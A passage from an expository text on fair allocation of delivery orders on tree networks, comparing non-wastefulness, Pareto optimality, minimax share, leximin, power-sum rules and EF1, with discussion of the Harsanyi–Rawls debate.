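The repair raises no agent's cost, so an allocation that meets the minimax share still meets it afterward. Hosseini and Schierreich, in *Delivering Fairly in the Gig Economy*, illustrate the repair with three agents who each have a cost of 3. The farthest order is three edges from the hub, so every allocation has a highest cost of at least 3. But one agent enters a branch only for an order that another agent passes. Giving the order to that other agent lowers the first agent's cost to 2 and leaves the others at 3, so the costs are no longer equal.

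### Checking an allocation

To check on a map whether an allocation is non-wasteful, one starts at each dead end and writes the name of the agent who serves it on every order along the path to the hub. The allocation is non-wasteful if every order has its own agent's name on it. Hosseini and Schierreich prove that a version of this check takes O(m²) steps.

They contrast this with Pareto optimality, which a planner can confirm only by ruling out every possible exchange, including exchanges of many orders among many agents. With 20 dead ends and three drivers, there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the dead ends alone. They base their claim that no fast check exists on a theorem from De Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues (2009), *On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division*, which states that deciding whether a given allocation is PO is coNP-complete for agents with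 additive preferences. Anyone who has an allocation that dominates the given one can quickly show that the given one is not PO. But a fast method for confirming that no such allocation exists would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (de Keijzer, 2008) turns a logical formula into an allocation that is PO exactly when no choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (2016) shows that checking whether an allocation is PO remains this hard even with only three different utility values.

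These theorems do not directly apply to deliveries because they concern agents who value the same item differently, whereas all drivers in the delivery model have the same costs. With identical additive costs, every allocation is PO, so no check is needed. Any difficulty in checking on a tree would have to come from shared travel, which the theorems do not cover.

For a fixed number of drivers, a planner can check in polynomial time whether an allocation is PO. Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm for finding the Pareto frontier lists every profile that a PO allocation can have, so the planner only has to see whether the allocation's profile is on the list. But the bound on the running time rises steeply with the number of drivers. Even for two drivers, it grows with the eighth power of m, compared with the square of m for checking non-wastefulness.

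### The price of non-wastefulness

Hosseini and Schierreich measure how much non-wastefulness can raise the total cost and the highest cost. For each, they compare non-wasteful allocations with the best allocation of any kind.

Requiring an allocation to be non-wasteful doesn't raise the lowest possible total cost or the lowest possible maximum cost. Every SO allocation is PO and therefore non-wasteful, so some non-wasteful allocation always achieves the lowest total. A planner can also take any allocation with the lowest maximum cost and apply the repair, which makes it non-wasteful without raising that maximum.

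The worst non-wasteful allocation can be far more expensive. Hosseini and Schierreich put the largest possible ratio to the lowest total at

n(m − n + 1) / m.

The ratio reaches this value on a tree where a single road of m − n orders leads from the hub to n dead ends, each one edge long. If each agent serves one dead end, each travels the whole road plus one edge, at a cost of m − n + 1. With 5 agents and 100 orders, each agent travels 96 edges, for a total of 480. One agent could serve every order by travelling 100 edges, so the ratio is 4.8. The ratio approaches n when there are many more orders than agents.

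The formula is too low when there are more than about half as many agents as orders. For example, with three agents and one order next to the hub with two dead ends beyond it, the lowest total is 3. If two agents take one dead end each and the third takes no orders, the allocation is non-wasteful and the total is 4. The formula gives 1, which would mean that no non-wasteful allocation exceeds the lowest total. In such cases, the worst allocation uses only some of the agents, because the number of dead ends limits how many can work without waste.

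The largest ratio for the highest cost is n. If n equally long roads leave the hub, each agent can take one and travel m/n. Giving all the roads to one agent is also non-wasteful, and that agent travels m. The ratio cannot be larger, because no agent travels more than m and the highest cost is never below m/n.

The range is this wide because the rule applies only to orders on the way to dead ends, so a non-wasteful allocation can assign the dead ends themselves in any way. A planner can scatter neighbouring dead ends among all the drivers, so that everyone repeats the same road, or give every dead end to one driver.

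Replacing non-wastefulness with Pareto optimality would not narrow the range. In the example with one long road, giving each agent one dead end is the leximin allocation, because an agent who served two would travel one more edge. In the example with n roads, giving everything to one agent is socially optimal. Both allocations are therefore Pareto optimal, though the first looks bad only on total cost and the second only on leximin fairness.

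### Is Pareto optimality a minimal demand?

If an allocation is not PO, there is another in which somebody travels less and nobody travels more, so no driver can object that the change makes their own trip longer. This argument for PO does not compare one driver's burden with another's, so people who disagree about total cost and equality can accept it. Non-wastefulness is a weaker condition than PO and should be easier still to accept. Hosseini and Schierreich call it "arguably one of the fundamental axioms" for distributing deliveries.

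This argument supports only the move from (5, 4) to (5, 3). It does not show that every PO allocation is better than every non-PO one. The profile (7, 0) is PO and (5, 4) is not, but moving from (5, 4) to (7, 0) would lengthen one driver's trip by 2 edges, and that driver could reasonably refuse.

Even that move does not benefit the driver whose cost stays at 5. A more cautious principle would reject an allocation only if another made every driver better off. By that standard, (5, 4) and even (5, 5) are acceptable, because the minimax share is 5. Rejecting them requires accepting that a benefit to one driver is enough when the other is unaffected.

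Whether the other driver is really unaffected depends on what drivers care about. In an example from Hosseini and Schierreich, two drivers deliver three orders from a hub with one house, u, on one side and two houses, w and then v, on the other. If one driver serves v and the other serves u and w, both travel 2 edges and neither envies the other. But the driver who serves v passes w anyway. If that driver also serves w, the costs become (2, 1), so that driver travels no farther than before but now envies the other.

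A driver who minds doing twice as much as a colleague may prefer the equal division, as may an observer who values equality for its own sake. The usual objection is that this is levelling down, because the equal division makes one driver travel an extra edge without shortening anyone's trip. The objection is strong if only distance matters, but weaker if the unequal division causes resentment, since the driver who goes to v is then worse off in a way the model leaves out.

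In paid work, drivers also care about income. *Equity-Driven Workload Allocation for Crowdsourced Last-Mile Delivery* (Sobhanan, Charkhgard and Dayarian) reports that fair compensation is the main reason independent couriers take part in crowdsourced delivery. *FairFoody* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues) found significant inequality in delivery agents' earnings on a food platform in three large Indian cities. If a platform pays by the parcel, a driver who hands over d saves an edge but loses a fee, and may be worse off. The delivery model avoids this problem by excluding payments.

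Even unpaid drivers may find deliveries a burden. Suppose each delivery is as much trouble as travelling half an edge. In the (5, 4) allocation, the driver who goes to g makes three deliveries and has a burden of 6.5, while the other makes four and has a burden of 6. If the first driver takes over d, the burdens become 7 and 4.5. The total still falls, but the first driver is now worse off and has a reason to refuse the extra parcel.

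A defender of Pareto optimality can answer all of these cases by including stops, pay and resentment in the costs. The principle is then hard to reject. But a map no longer shows whether an allocation satisfies it, and giving an order to a driver who already passes the address may no longer be an improvement.

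## Leximin: putting the worst-off agent first

On the seven-order tree, moving from (7, 0) to (5, 3) adds one edge to the total and takes two edges off the longest trip. Under leximin, any change that shortens the longest trip is an improvement, however much it lengthens the other drivers' trips. On some trees, shortening the busiest driver's trip slightly makes the others' trips much longer, and the case for leximin depends on whether that small reduction should still take priority.

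### Beyond the highest cost

The minimax share limits only the highest cost. Suppose three agents divide three tasks that cost 10, 1 and 1, each at the end of its own road. Somebody has to do the long task, so the minimax share is 10. If one agent does the long task, another does both short ones and the third does nothing, the costs are (10, 2, 0). Nobody's cost exceeds 10, so this allocation is MMS. Leximin gives the short tasks to different agents, which lowers the second-highest cost and produces (10, 1, 1).

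The MMS allocation is not EF1. If the agent with two short tasks drops one, its cost is still 1, while the idle agent's cost is 0. So MMS implies EF1 for two agents with the same additive costs, but not for three.

Also requiring efficiency wouldn't rule out either allocation. No two tasks share a road, so both allocations have the minimum total cost of 12 and are Pareto optimal. With ten short tasks instead of two, MMS would even allow (10, 10, 0), whereas leximin selects (10, 5, 5).

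With only two agents, any allocation that is both MMS and PO is leximin optimal. Any two MMS allocations have the same highest cost, so if one has a lower second cost, it Pareto dominates the other, after the agents swap bundles if necessary.

### Why a leximin allocation always exists

Leximin ranks cost profiles much as a dictionary orders words. A tree has finitely many allocations (nᵐ), so at least one has the best profile.

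Every leximin optimal allocation is both MMS and PO, so every tree has an allocation that is both. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no other combination of MMS or EF1 with SO or PO is guaranteed for every tree.

The link to MMS depends on agents having identical costs, because they all have the same share only in that case. When costs differ, a leximin allocation still exists, but it may treat one agent badly. Chen and Liu give an example with five agents and seven chores, in which each agent's costs for all seven add up to 55. Three of the chores cost the first agent 6 each and any other agent 18.1 each. Leximin gives all three to the first agent, because their total cost to that agent is 18, just below the 18.1 that another agent would bear for one of them. An equal share of 55 is 11, and the first agent's cost would still be 12 after dropping one chore. Chen and Liu prove that this cannot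 happen with three or four agents whose costs are additive.

They also study a refined version of leximin in which, if two agents have the same cost, the one with more chores counts as worse off. They prove that for agents with identical costs, this version prevents strong envy, which means that if one agent envies another, giving the envied agent a copy of any chore from the envious agent's bundle ends the envy.

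On the seven-order tree, the refined rule selects the bundles {e, f, g} and {a, b, c, d}, with costs (5, 4), because the driver with cost 5 then has only three orders, compared with at least four in every (5, 3) allocation. But (5, 4) is not Pareto optimal. Chen and Liu guarantee Pareto optimality for the refined rule only if every additional chore changes an agent's cost, and on a tree many orders add no cost.

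### The shared trunk

Leximin can be very expensive when one long road leads to several separate stops. With seven orders and two agents, the tree has five houses along a shared road, or trunk, and two dead ends, x and y:

```
h --- 1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4 --- 5 --- x
                              |
                              y
```

An agent who serves x or y passes all five houses on the trunk. If one agent serves both dead ends, the best profile is (7, 0). If each agent serves one, both travel 6 edges. These are the only two profiles on the Pareto frontier, and leximin selects (6, 6) because its worst-off agent travels 6 edges rather than 7. Compared with (7, 0), one agent travels 1 edge less and the other 6 more, so the total rises from 7 to 12. MMS also requires (6, 6), since the minimax share is 6.

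The tree with one edge to a junction and two roads of 50 houses had the same shape, but there leximin added little to the total. Suppose the trunk has length t and each of the two roads has length a. Either one agent covers both roads, giving (t + 2a, 0), or each agent takes one, giving (t + a, t + a). Sending out the second agent saves the first a edges, gives the second t + a edges, and raises the total by t. When t is 1 and a is 50, the first agent saves 50 edges and the second travels 51. When t is 5 and a is 1, the first saves 1 and the second travels 6. Leximin sends out both agents in both cases, and would do the same for any longer trunk.

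Adding a single house can change how leximin divides the work. Without y, the tree is a dead-end road, and leximin gives everything to one agent, so the profile is (6, 0). Adding y next door to x changes the leximin profile to (6, 6), so a second driver travels 6 edges because of one extra parcel.

The effect is larger with more agents. Suppose four agents share 100 orders, with 96 houses on the trunk and four dead ends beyond it. An agent who serves k of the dead ends travels 96 + k edges. The table lists the ways to divide the dead ends when the trunk houses go to agents who pass them anyway.

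| Dead ends per agent | Cost profile | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | (100, 0, 0, 0) | 100 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | (99, 97, 0, 0) | 196 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | (98, 98, 0, 0) | 196 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | (98, 97, 97, 0) | 292 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | (97, 97, 97, 97) | 388 |

Leximin ranks each row as better than the one before it. Moving from the fourth row to the fifth shortens one agent's route by 1 edge and sends an agent who had stayed at home on a route of 97 edges. The total in the last row is almost four times the minimum, the largest multiple that MMS can force with four agents and 100 orders.

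### Four axioms that imply leximin

Leximin has a defence in social choice theory, the study of how to combine the interests of individuals into a ranking for the group. The economist Peter Hammond published the central argument in 1976, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used it to show that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies four axioms. They consider a planner who knows each person's welfare in every option and must rank all the options consistently, whatever the welfare levels are. There must be at least three options. With costs in place of welfare, so that lower numbers are better, the axioms are:

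- Anonymity: if the agents exchange their costs in the same way in every option, the ranking of the options stays the same.
- Strong Pareto: if no agent has a higher cost in x than in y, then x is at least as good as y. If some agent also has a lower cost in x, then x is better.
- Independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on the agents' costs in x and y, and not on their costs in any other option.
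- Equity: x is better than y if every agent other than i and j has the same cost in both, and c(y, i) > c(x, i) > c(x, j) > c(y, j), where c(x, i) is agent i's cost in option x.

The equity axiom covers conflicts between two agents. If agent i has a higher cost than agent j under both x and y, and i prefers x while j prefers y, the axiom favours x, whatever the size of i's gain or j's loss. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that their version is slightly stronger than Hammond's.

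The equity axiom and strong Pareto together rank (6, 6) above (7, 0). The equity axiom ranks (6.5, 6.2) above (7, 0), since 7 > 6.5 > 6.2 > 0, and strong Pareto ranks (6, 6) above (6.5, 6.2), because both agents travel less. The intermediate profile is needed because the equity axiom requires agent i's cost to remain strictly higher than agent j's, and in (6, 6) the costs are equal. No allocation of the tree produces (6.5, 6.2), but the axioms apply to every conceivable list of costs.

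Repeated use of the equity axiom lets one agent's interest override the interests of many. In the example with four agents, start from (100, 0, 0, 0) and set the first agent against each of the others in turn:

(100, 0, 0, 0) → (99.5, 98, 0, 0) → (99, 98, 98, 0) → (98.5, 98, 98, 98).

Each step lowers the first agent's cost by half an edge and raises another agent's by 98, and the equity axiom counts each as an improvement. By strong Pareto, (97, 97, 97, 97) is better still. The same method works with a thousand agents. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves a general result of this kind. If a rule satisfies independence and handles every conflict between two people equitably, it is equitable in the same sense in all other cases, provided that people's welfare can take any values.

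Anyone who prefers (7, 0) to (6, 6) must reject at least one axiom. Ranking by total cost satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and independence, so the disagreement is about equity. Utilitarians count each edge the same whoever travels it, whereas the equity axiom ignores how many edges one agent saves and the other adds. One could reasonably reject both positions and give the worse-off agent's edges more weight, but not infinitely more.

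### Comparing levels and comparing gains

D'Aspremont and Gevers explain why the axioms rule out that middle position. They derive leximin a second time without the equity axiom, by restricting what the planner may know. The planner can compare how well off people are, but not how much they gain or lose, so applying the same increasing function to everyone's welfare must leave the ranking unchanged. A separability axiom adds that people whose welfare is the same in every option do not affect the ranking.

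Given these two restrictions together with anonymity, strong Pareto and independence, conflicts between two people must either always be decided in favor of the worse-off person or always in favor of the better-off person. Ruling out the second rule leaves leximin. Leximin ignores the size of losses because the planner cannot, or will not, measure them.

This can help when a planner doesn't know how tiring long trips are. Squaring the distances on the seven-order tree changed which allocation had the lowest total burden, but it would not change the leximin ranking. Neither would any other formula in which a longer trip is always more tiring, as long as the same formula applies to every driver.

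Leximin, by contrast, depends on each driver's whole load. Suppose one driver on the seven-order tree has already travelled 3 edges in the morning. Serving a and c would bring that driver to 6, with the other at 5. Serving only a would bring the driver to 4, with the other at 6. The larger load is 6 in both arrangements, so leximin now selects the second, because its smaller load is 4 rather than 5. The morning's travel doesn't affect which arrangement minimises the total, because it adds 3 to every option. D'Aspremont and Gevers build the same insensitivity into their axioms for utilitarianism, which allow the planner to compare gains but not levels.

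They are sceptical of choosing leximin merely because it needs less information. Once a planner can compare people, they argue, the difference in how hard the information is to gather is illusory. Deliveries support this view to some extent, since a map shows both how far each driver travels and how much farther one trip is than another. A planner who sees that a change saves 1 edge and adds 97 needs some reason to ignore those amounts. Not knowing how drivers experience distance is a reason, but fatigue would have to increase very steeply to justify the last step in the table.

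### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi also made the best-known attack on giving the worst-off person absolute priority. He was criticising the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle holds that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. The principle uses maximin, which depends only on the lowest position, but Rawls favoured the lexicographic version, now known as leximin, when a more specific rule is necessary.

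Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, begins with maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. In his example, a person in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The flight carries a tiny risk of death, so the Chicago job has the worse possible outcome. Under maximin, the person should take the New York job however small the risk is. Harsanyi points out that the same reasoning would prevent people from crossing a street.

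Harsanyi then gives a moral example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is enough of an antibiotic to treat only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Under the difference principle, the drug would go to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it should go to the other patient, whom it would restore to health. More generally, he objects that under this principle a trivial benefit to the worst-off person would outweigh the most important interests of everyone else.

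Both parts of Harsanyi's criticism apply to the thought experiment of the impartial observer. In Rawls's version, people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. In Harsanyi's view, a person who uses maximin there, instead of assuming an equal chance of each position, acts as if the worst position were certain or nearly certain.

For the delivery trees, we can calculate how pessimistic such a person would have to be. Suppose a driver cares only about expected distance and believes the chance of getting the longer trip is q. On the trunk tree, (6, 6) guarantees a trip of 6 edges, while (7, 0) has an expected trip of 7q, so the driver prefers (6, 6) only if q is greater than 6/7, or about 86 percent. On the seven-order tree, the expected trip under (5, 3) is 3 + 2q, so the driver prefers it to (7, 0) if q is greater than 60 percent. With two agents and a trunk tree of 100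 edges, q would have to exceed 99 percent. Real drivers may dislike risk, which would lower these thresholds, but an equal chance of either role makes q only 50 percent, far below 99 percent.

### What Rawls replied

Part of Rawls's answer was to separate two principles that Harsanyi had treated together. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and he tries to defend the first with reasons that do not depend on the second. If he succeeds, the examples about flights and streets and the percentages above are irrelevant, but the antibiotic example still applies.

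Rawls replied to that example that maximin is for large questions about the structure of society, not for small ones such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found this reply inept, because a country must also decide whether its health service should favour the patients who can benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, and that decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asked what number of people could possibly mark the boundary between the two kinds of morality.

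Rawls (1999) gives a better reply in the revised edition of his 1971 book, *A Theory of Justice*. He considers the complaint that a billion-dollar gain for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He also gives a numerical version, in which one option pays either 0 or n and the other pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because 1/n is more than 0. As n grows, however, that option's advantage in the worst case shrinks and its disadvantage in the best case increases.

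Rawls answers that such choices do not arise in real cases. The difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, alongside equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. In such a society, the better-off gain mainly through training and work that also benefit others. Rawls expects a competitive economy and widening opportunities to keep inequalities from becoming excessive, so society does not have to choose between a penny for one group and a billion dollars for another.

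The trunk tree is a real case of the kind that Rawls thought a just society would exclude, and it requires only a long road with two houses at the end. With two agents and m edges, the choice is between (m, 0) and (m − 1, m − 1). The second division spares the worst-off agent 1 edge but gives the other m − 1 more, a number that grows without limit as the road gets longer.

So people who apply leximin to tasks can't rely on Rawls's assurance that extreme trade-offs won't occur, and have to check the network for them. This does not refute Rawls, who said that his principle was not meant for dividing arbitrary amounts of something among given individuals. Dividing parcels among drivers is very close to that. Harsanyi's question about numbers of people also matters less here, because the trade-off depends on the available options. Two drivers, for example, can face an extreme trade-off on one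 road and a mild one on another.

Rawls also connected the difference principle with Kant's requirement to treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replied that withholding a resource from someone does not use that person as a means. He argued that the phrase refers to using a person's body or abilities to serve others without proper concern for that person's own interests. By this definition, (7, 0) is more troubling than the antibiotic case, since one driver's labour spares the other from working at all. But Harsanyi also warned that the Kantian argument can count against the difference principle as well as for it. It does so on the trunk tree, where (6, 6) has the second driver make a trip of 6 edges to spare the first driver 1 edge.

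Rawls's concern with people's long-term prospects suggests a more practical defence of leximin: applying it to total travel over several days. Taking turns saved each driver only one edge over two days on the seven-order tree, but it saves far more on a trunk. Two drivers who alternate between (7, 0) and (0, 7) each travel 7 edges over two days, compared with 12 under daily leximin, and leximin ranks (7, 7) above (12, 12). With four agents and 100 orders, a four-day rotation reduces each agent's total from 388 edges to 100. The trade-off remains for a one-off job, where Harsanyi's objection is convincing if the trunk is long.

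### A compromise between the total and the worst-off

One way to give priority to the worst-off without making it absolute is to choose a number p of at least 1 and minimise

c(A₁)ᵖ + … + c(Aₙ)ᵖ.

When p is 1, the sum is the total cost. As p increases, long trips count for more. The earlier illustration, where burden was the square of distance, used p = 2. Every allocation that minimises the sum is Pareto optimal, because lowering one agent's cost without raising another's always lowers the sum.

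For a large enough p, the rule agrees with leximin. Suppose two profiles first differ at a place where the better one under leximin has x and the worse one has a larger number y. From that place on, the entries add at most n·xᵖ to the better profile's sum and at least yᵖ to the worse profile's sum. If x is 0, the better profile has the lower sum. Otherwise, it has the lower sum once p is large enough that (y/x)ᵖ exceeds n. A tree has only finitely many profiles, so some p is large enough for every pair.

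How large p must be depends on the tree. On the seven-order tree, any p slightly above 1 selects (6, 1) over (7, 0), which have the same total. The rule switches to (5, 3) when p reaches about 1.68. On the trunk tree, (6, 6) has the lower sum only if

2 · 6ᵖ < 7ᵖ, or p > ln 2 / ln(7/6) ≈ 4.5.

| p | Seven-order tree | Trunk tree with 7 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 0) or (6, 1) | (7, 0) |
| 1.5 | (6, 1) | (7, 0) |
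| 2 | (5, 3) | (7, 0) |
| 5 | (5, 3) | (6, 6) |

At p = 2 the compromise gives results many people would want. It allows 1 extra edge in total to shorten the longest trip from 7 to 5, but not 5 extra edges to shorten it from 7 to 6. However, it no longer guarantees the minimax share, since the 7 in (7, 0) exceeds the trunk tree's share of 6.

For the trunk tree with 100 edges and four agents, the rule gives one agent all the tasks until p reaches about 34. It then selects (98, 98, 0, 0), where two agents each visit two dead ends. It sends out all four agents only once p reaches about 68. At that point a trip of 98 edges counts as twice the burden of a trip of 97, which is hard to believe as a description of fatigue or to defend as a moral weighting.

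Power sums avoid the stark choice that d'Aspremont and Gevers describe because they depend on comparisons of gains as well as levels. The planner therefore has to choose p, and different values can lead to different allocations. The unit of distance doesn't affect the allocation, because switching from kilometres to metres multiplies all the sums by the same factor.

The meaning of p is easiest to see on a trunk of length t with two separate roads of length a. The rule sends out the second driver when

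(t + 2a)ᵖ > 2(t + a)ᵖ.

For p = 2, this happens when each separate road is longer than about 71 percent of the trunk, and for p = 3, when each is longer than about 35 percent. Drivers who have no view on what p should be may well have a view on when a second van should go out, and they can use that view to choose p.

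## Why envy-freeness up to one item can rule out Pareto optimality

Total cost, leximin and the power sums can each be used to select a Pareto optimal allocation, though not always the same one. With EF1, this is not always possible. Every tree has a Pareto optimal allocation and, as Hosseini and colleagues prove, an EF1 allocation, but on some trees no allocation is both.

### The proof on the seven-order tree

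On the seven-order tree, a road runs from the hub through b, d, e and f to g. Order c is next to b, and a is on the other side of the hub. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, the driver who serves g also serves d, e and f, because the trip to g already passes them.

The first driver therefore has d, e, f and g, and possibly some of the other orders. If g is removed, f remains, so the first driver's cost is at least 4. If any other order is removed, g remains, so the cost is at least 5. The second driver has at most a, b and c, which together cost 3. The first driver still envies the second driver whichever order is removed, so no PO allocation is EF1.

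The argument uses Pareto optimality only in its first step, where non-wastefulness would be enough. Since g is the only dead end at or beyond d, e and f, a non-wasteful allocation also gives all four orders to the same driver. EF1 therefore conflicts with non-wastefulness too, even though it is weaker than Pareto optimality. In every EF1 allocation of this tree, the second driver goes past b for an order that the first driver passes anyway.

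Hosseini and Schierreich prove the same conflict with only four orders. They start from the three-house tree, with u on one side of the hub and w and then v on the other. The bundles {w, v} and {u} are non-wasteful, and they are EF1 because dropping v reduces the first bundle's cost from 2 to 1. Adding a house x beyond v makes EF1 and non-wastefulness incompatible. In a non-wasteful allocation, whoever serves x also serves w and v, at a cost of at least 3, while the other driver serves at most u, at a cost of at most 1. Dropping x still leaves the first driver with a cost of at least 2.

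### The dead-end road

The conflict is starkest when all the houses stand on one road:

```
h --- 1 --- 2 --- 3 --- ... --- m
```

With two drivers, the only PO profile is (m, 0), which total cost and leximin both select.

The allocation nevertheless violates EF1 whenever m is 2 or more. Dropping one order saves the working driver at most one edge, so that driver's cost is still at least m − 1, which exceeds the idle driver's cost of 0.

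An allocation is EF1 exactly when different drivers serve the last two houses, m − 1 and m. Suppose the first driver serves house m, and let j be the farthest house that the second driver serves. The first driver then serves every house between j and m. If there are any, the first driver would still have to go beyond j without house m, and the envy would remain. EF1 therefore requires j = m − 1. The other houses can go to either driver, and the costs are always (m, m − 1).

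On a road with 100 houses, one driver could serve houses 1 to 98 and house 100, and the other only house 99. This allocation is EF1, but the second driver travels 99 edges to make one delivery to a house that the first driver already passes.

### Weaker versions of EF1

One response is to relax the fairness condition. Under EFk, an agent may drop up to k orders before comparing costs. Under α-EF1, where α is a number between 0 and 1, an agent compares only a fraction of the remaining cost, so the condition becomes

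α · c(Aᵢ \ {x}) ≤ c(Aⱼ)

for some order x in Aᵢ.

On the seven-order tree, relaxing EF1 to either EF2 or ¾-EF1 would be enough to allow a PO allocation. One such allocation gives {d, e, f, g} to the first driver and {a, b, c} to the second. It is EF2 because dropping f and g lowers the first driver's cost to 3, which equals the second driver's cost. It is also ¾-EF1 because dropping only g leaves the first driver with a cost of 4, and three quarters of 4 is 3.

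Neither change helps on a long enough dead-end road. If the road has m > k houses, the working driver's cost is still at least m − k after k removals. Any positive fraction of that cost exceeds the idle driver's cost of 0.

Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar (2026), in *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity*, prove that this holds for chores generally. For every positive α and every k, they construct a problem in which no PO allocation satisfies even the combined condition α-EFk. The problem has k + 1 chores, and any non-empty bundle costs 1. For example, suppose two drivers have k + 1 parcels to deliver to the same apartment building, and the trip is the same however many parcels a driver carries. If both drivers went, one could stay at home without lengthening the other's trip, so a PO allocation sends only one. After dropping k parcels, that driver still has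 one to deliver, at a cost of 1. The example needs k + 1 parcels because with k or fewer the driver could drop them all, and the condition would be trivially satisfied.

They also give a version with two agents who have different costs. Suppose one agent drives a van at a cost of 1 for any number of parcels, and the other rides a bicycle at a cost of 1 per parcel. Whenever both have work, the cyclist can hand everything to the van driver, whose cost stays at 1. Every PO allocation therefore again gives all the parcels to one agent, so the result is the same even though the cyclist's costs are additive.

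These examples compare a working agent with an idle one, whose cost of zero rules out any positive approximation ratio. But the approximation can be almost as poor when both agents work. If we take a dead-end road of m houses and add one house on the other side of the hub, the PO profiles are (m, 1) and (m + 1, 0). In the first, the driver on the long road still has a cost of m − 1 after the best removal, so α can be at most 1/(m − 1), which is about 1 percent for m = 100.

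### What happens when an order changes hands

With additive costs that are the same for every agent, EF1 and Pareto optimality never conflict, because every leximin allocation is EF1. Suppose a leximin allocation were not EF1. Some agent i would then envy another agent j even after dropping any one chore. Agent i has at least one chore x with a positive cost, and since the envy survives dropping it,

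c(Aᵢ) − c(x) > c(Aⱼ).

Moving x from i to j lowers agent i's cost and makes agent j's cost c(Aⱼ) + c(x), which is less than c(Aᵢ) by the inequality. Both agents now have a lower cost than agent i had before, and everyone else's cost is unchanged. The new allocation therefore leximin dominates the old one, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof depends on x adding exactly as much to the receiver's cost as it removes from the giver's. On a tree, these two amounts can differ greatly. The table shows what happens on the seven-order tree when the first driver, who has {d, e, f, g}, gives one order to the second, who has {a, b, c}. Their costs before the move are 5 and 3.

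| Order moved | First driver saves | Second driver adds | New cost of first driver | New cost of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| e | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| f | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| g | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The first driver passes d, e and f on the way to g, so giving one of them away doesn't shorten the trip. Giving away g shortens it by one edge. The second driver has to travel every edge beyond b, whichever order is transferred. None of the four transfers shortens the longest trip, so leximin still selects (5, 3).

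All four transfers nevertheless produce an EF1 allocation. After the last one, for example, the second driver has {a, b, c, g} at a cost of 7, which would fall to 3 without g, and the first driver's cost is 4. The EF1 test hypothetically removes an order from the envious driver's list. In a real transfer, a driver must still deliver that order, and the test does not limit the cost to that driver.

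### Why goods behave differently

Shared travel would cause no conflict between EF1 and PO if the items were goods. For goods, EF1 means that any envy disappears when some item is removed from the envied bundle, and a leximin allocation maximizes the lowest value first. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar include a proof that when all agents have the same submodular values, every leximin allocation of goods is both EF1 and PO.

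The argument follows the same plan as the one for additive chores. Suppose agent i has a bundle worth r and envies agent j no matter which single good is removed from j's bundle. Some good g in j's bundle must add value to i's bundle. Otherwise, by submodularity, all of j's goods together would add nothing to i's bundle, which is impossible because j's bundle alone is worth more than r. Moving g to agent i gives i more than r. Agent j still has more than r, because i envies j even without g. Both agents now have more than r, whereas i had only r before, so the original allocation was not leximin.

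In both proofs, the failure of EF1 bounds what is left in the giver's bundle. For goods, this bound ensures that a transfer doesn't leave the giver with too little. A transfer of chores could instead leave the receiver with too much, and the bound helps only if the receiver's extra cost matches the giver's saving.

Suppose two walkers on the dead-end road divide passes for viewpoints 1 to m, where each pass lets its holder walk as far as that viewpoint. Both want to walk as far as possible, so a set of passes is worth the distance to its farthest viewpoint. If one walker gets pass m and the other gets pass m − 1, their values are m and m − 1. No division improves on this, and it is EF1. The same division makes two drivers duplicate almost the whole journey, because the shared stretch that benefits both walkers is extra travel for the drivers.

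An allocation that is both EF1 and PO also exists for chores without shared travel, even when agents have different costs. Mahara proved this for all additive chores; it was previously known only in restricted cases, such as two or three agents. Mahara assigns each agent a positive weight and considers the allocations that minimise the weighted sum of costs, all of which are PO. The minimisation also yields a price for every chore. A fixed-point argument shows that, for some choice of weights, each agent has an optimal allocation in which the total price of their bundle is no higher than anyone else's. This allocation may differ between agents. After a slight perturbation of the costs, a step-by-step procedure finds one optimal allocation that is EF1 for all of them.

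With additive costs, a chore can go to any agent for whom its weighted cost is lowest, wherever the other chores go, so the procedure can move tied chores one at a time without raising the weighted sum. This is impossible on the dead-end road. If two drivers have equal weights, only two allocations minimise the sum, and both have one driver serving every house. Each driver is content when the other does all the work, but any allocation that splits the houses between them has a higher weighted sum. An order on a tree also has no fixed price, because its cost depends on where the driver is already going.

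### Agents with different values

Leximin's success with submodular goods depends on agents having the same values. In 2026, two papers independently showed that no other rule can combine EF1 and PO when values differ, which settled a well-known open question.

Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar use two agents and six goods. One can think of the goods as books, each covering some of seven topics, where a set of books is worth the number of different topics it covers. The agents get the same topics from every book except r and r′, whose roles are reversed:

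| Book | Topics for agent 1 | Topics for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| p₂ | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| p₃ | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| q | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| r | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| r′ | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Only p₁ covers topic 1, and only p₂ covers topic 2, so an agent with all seven topics must hold both books. This leaves the other agent with at most five topics. Checking the remaining cases shows that the agents cannot both have six. The best possible outcomes are therefore (7, 5) and (5, 7), and each comes from only one allocation.

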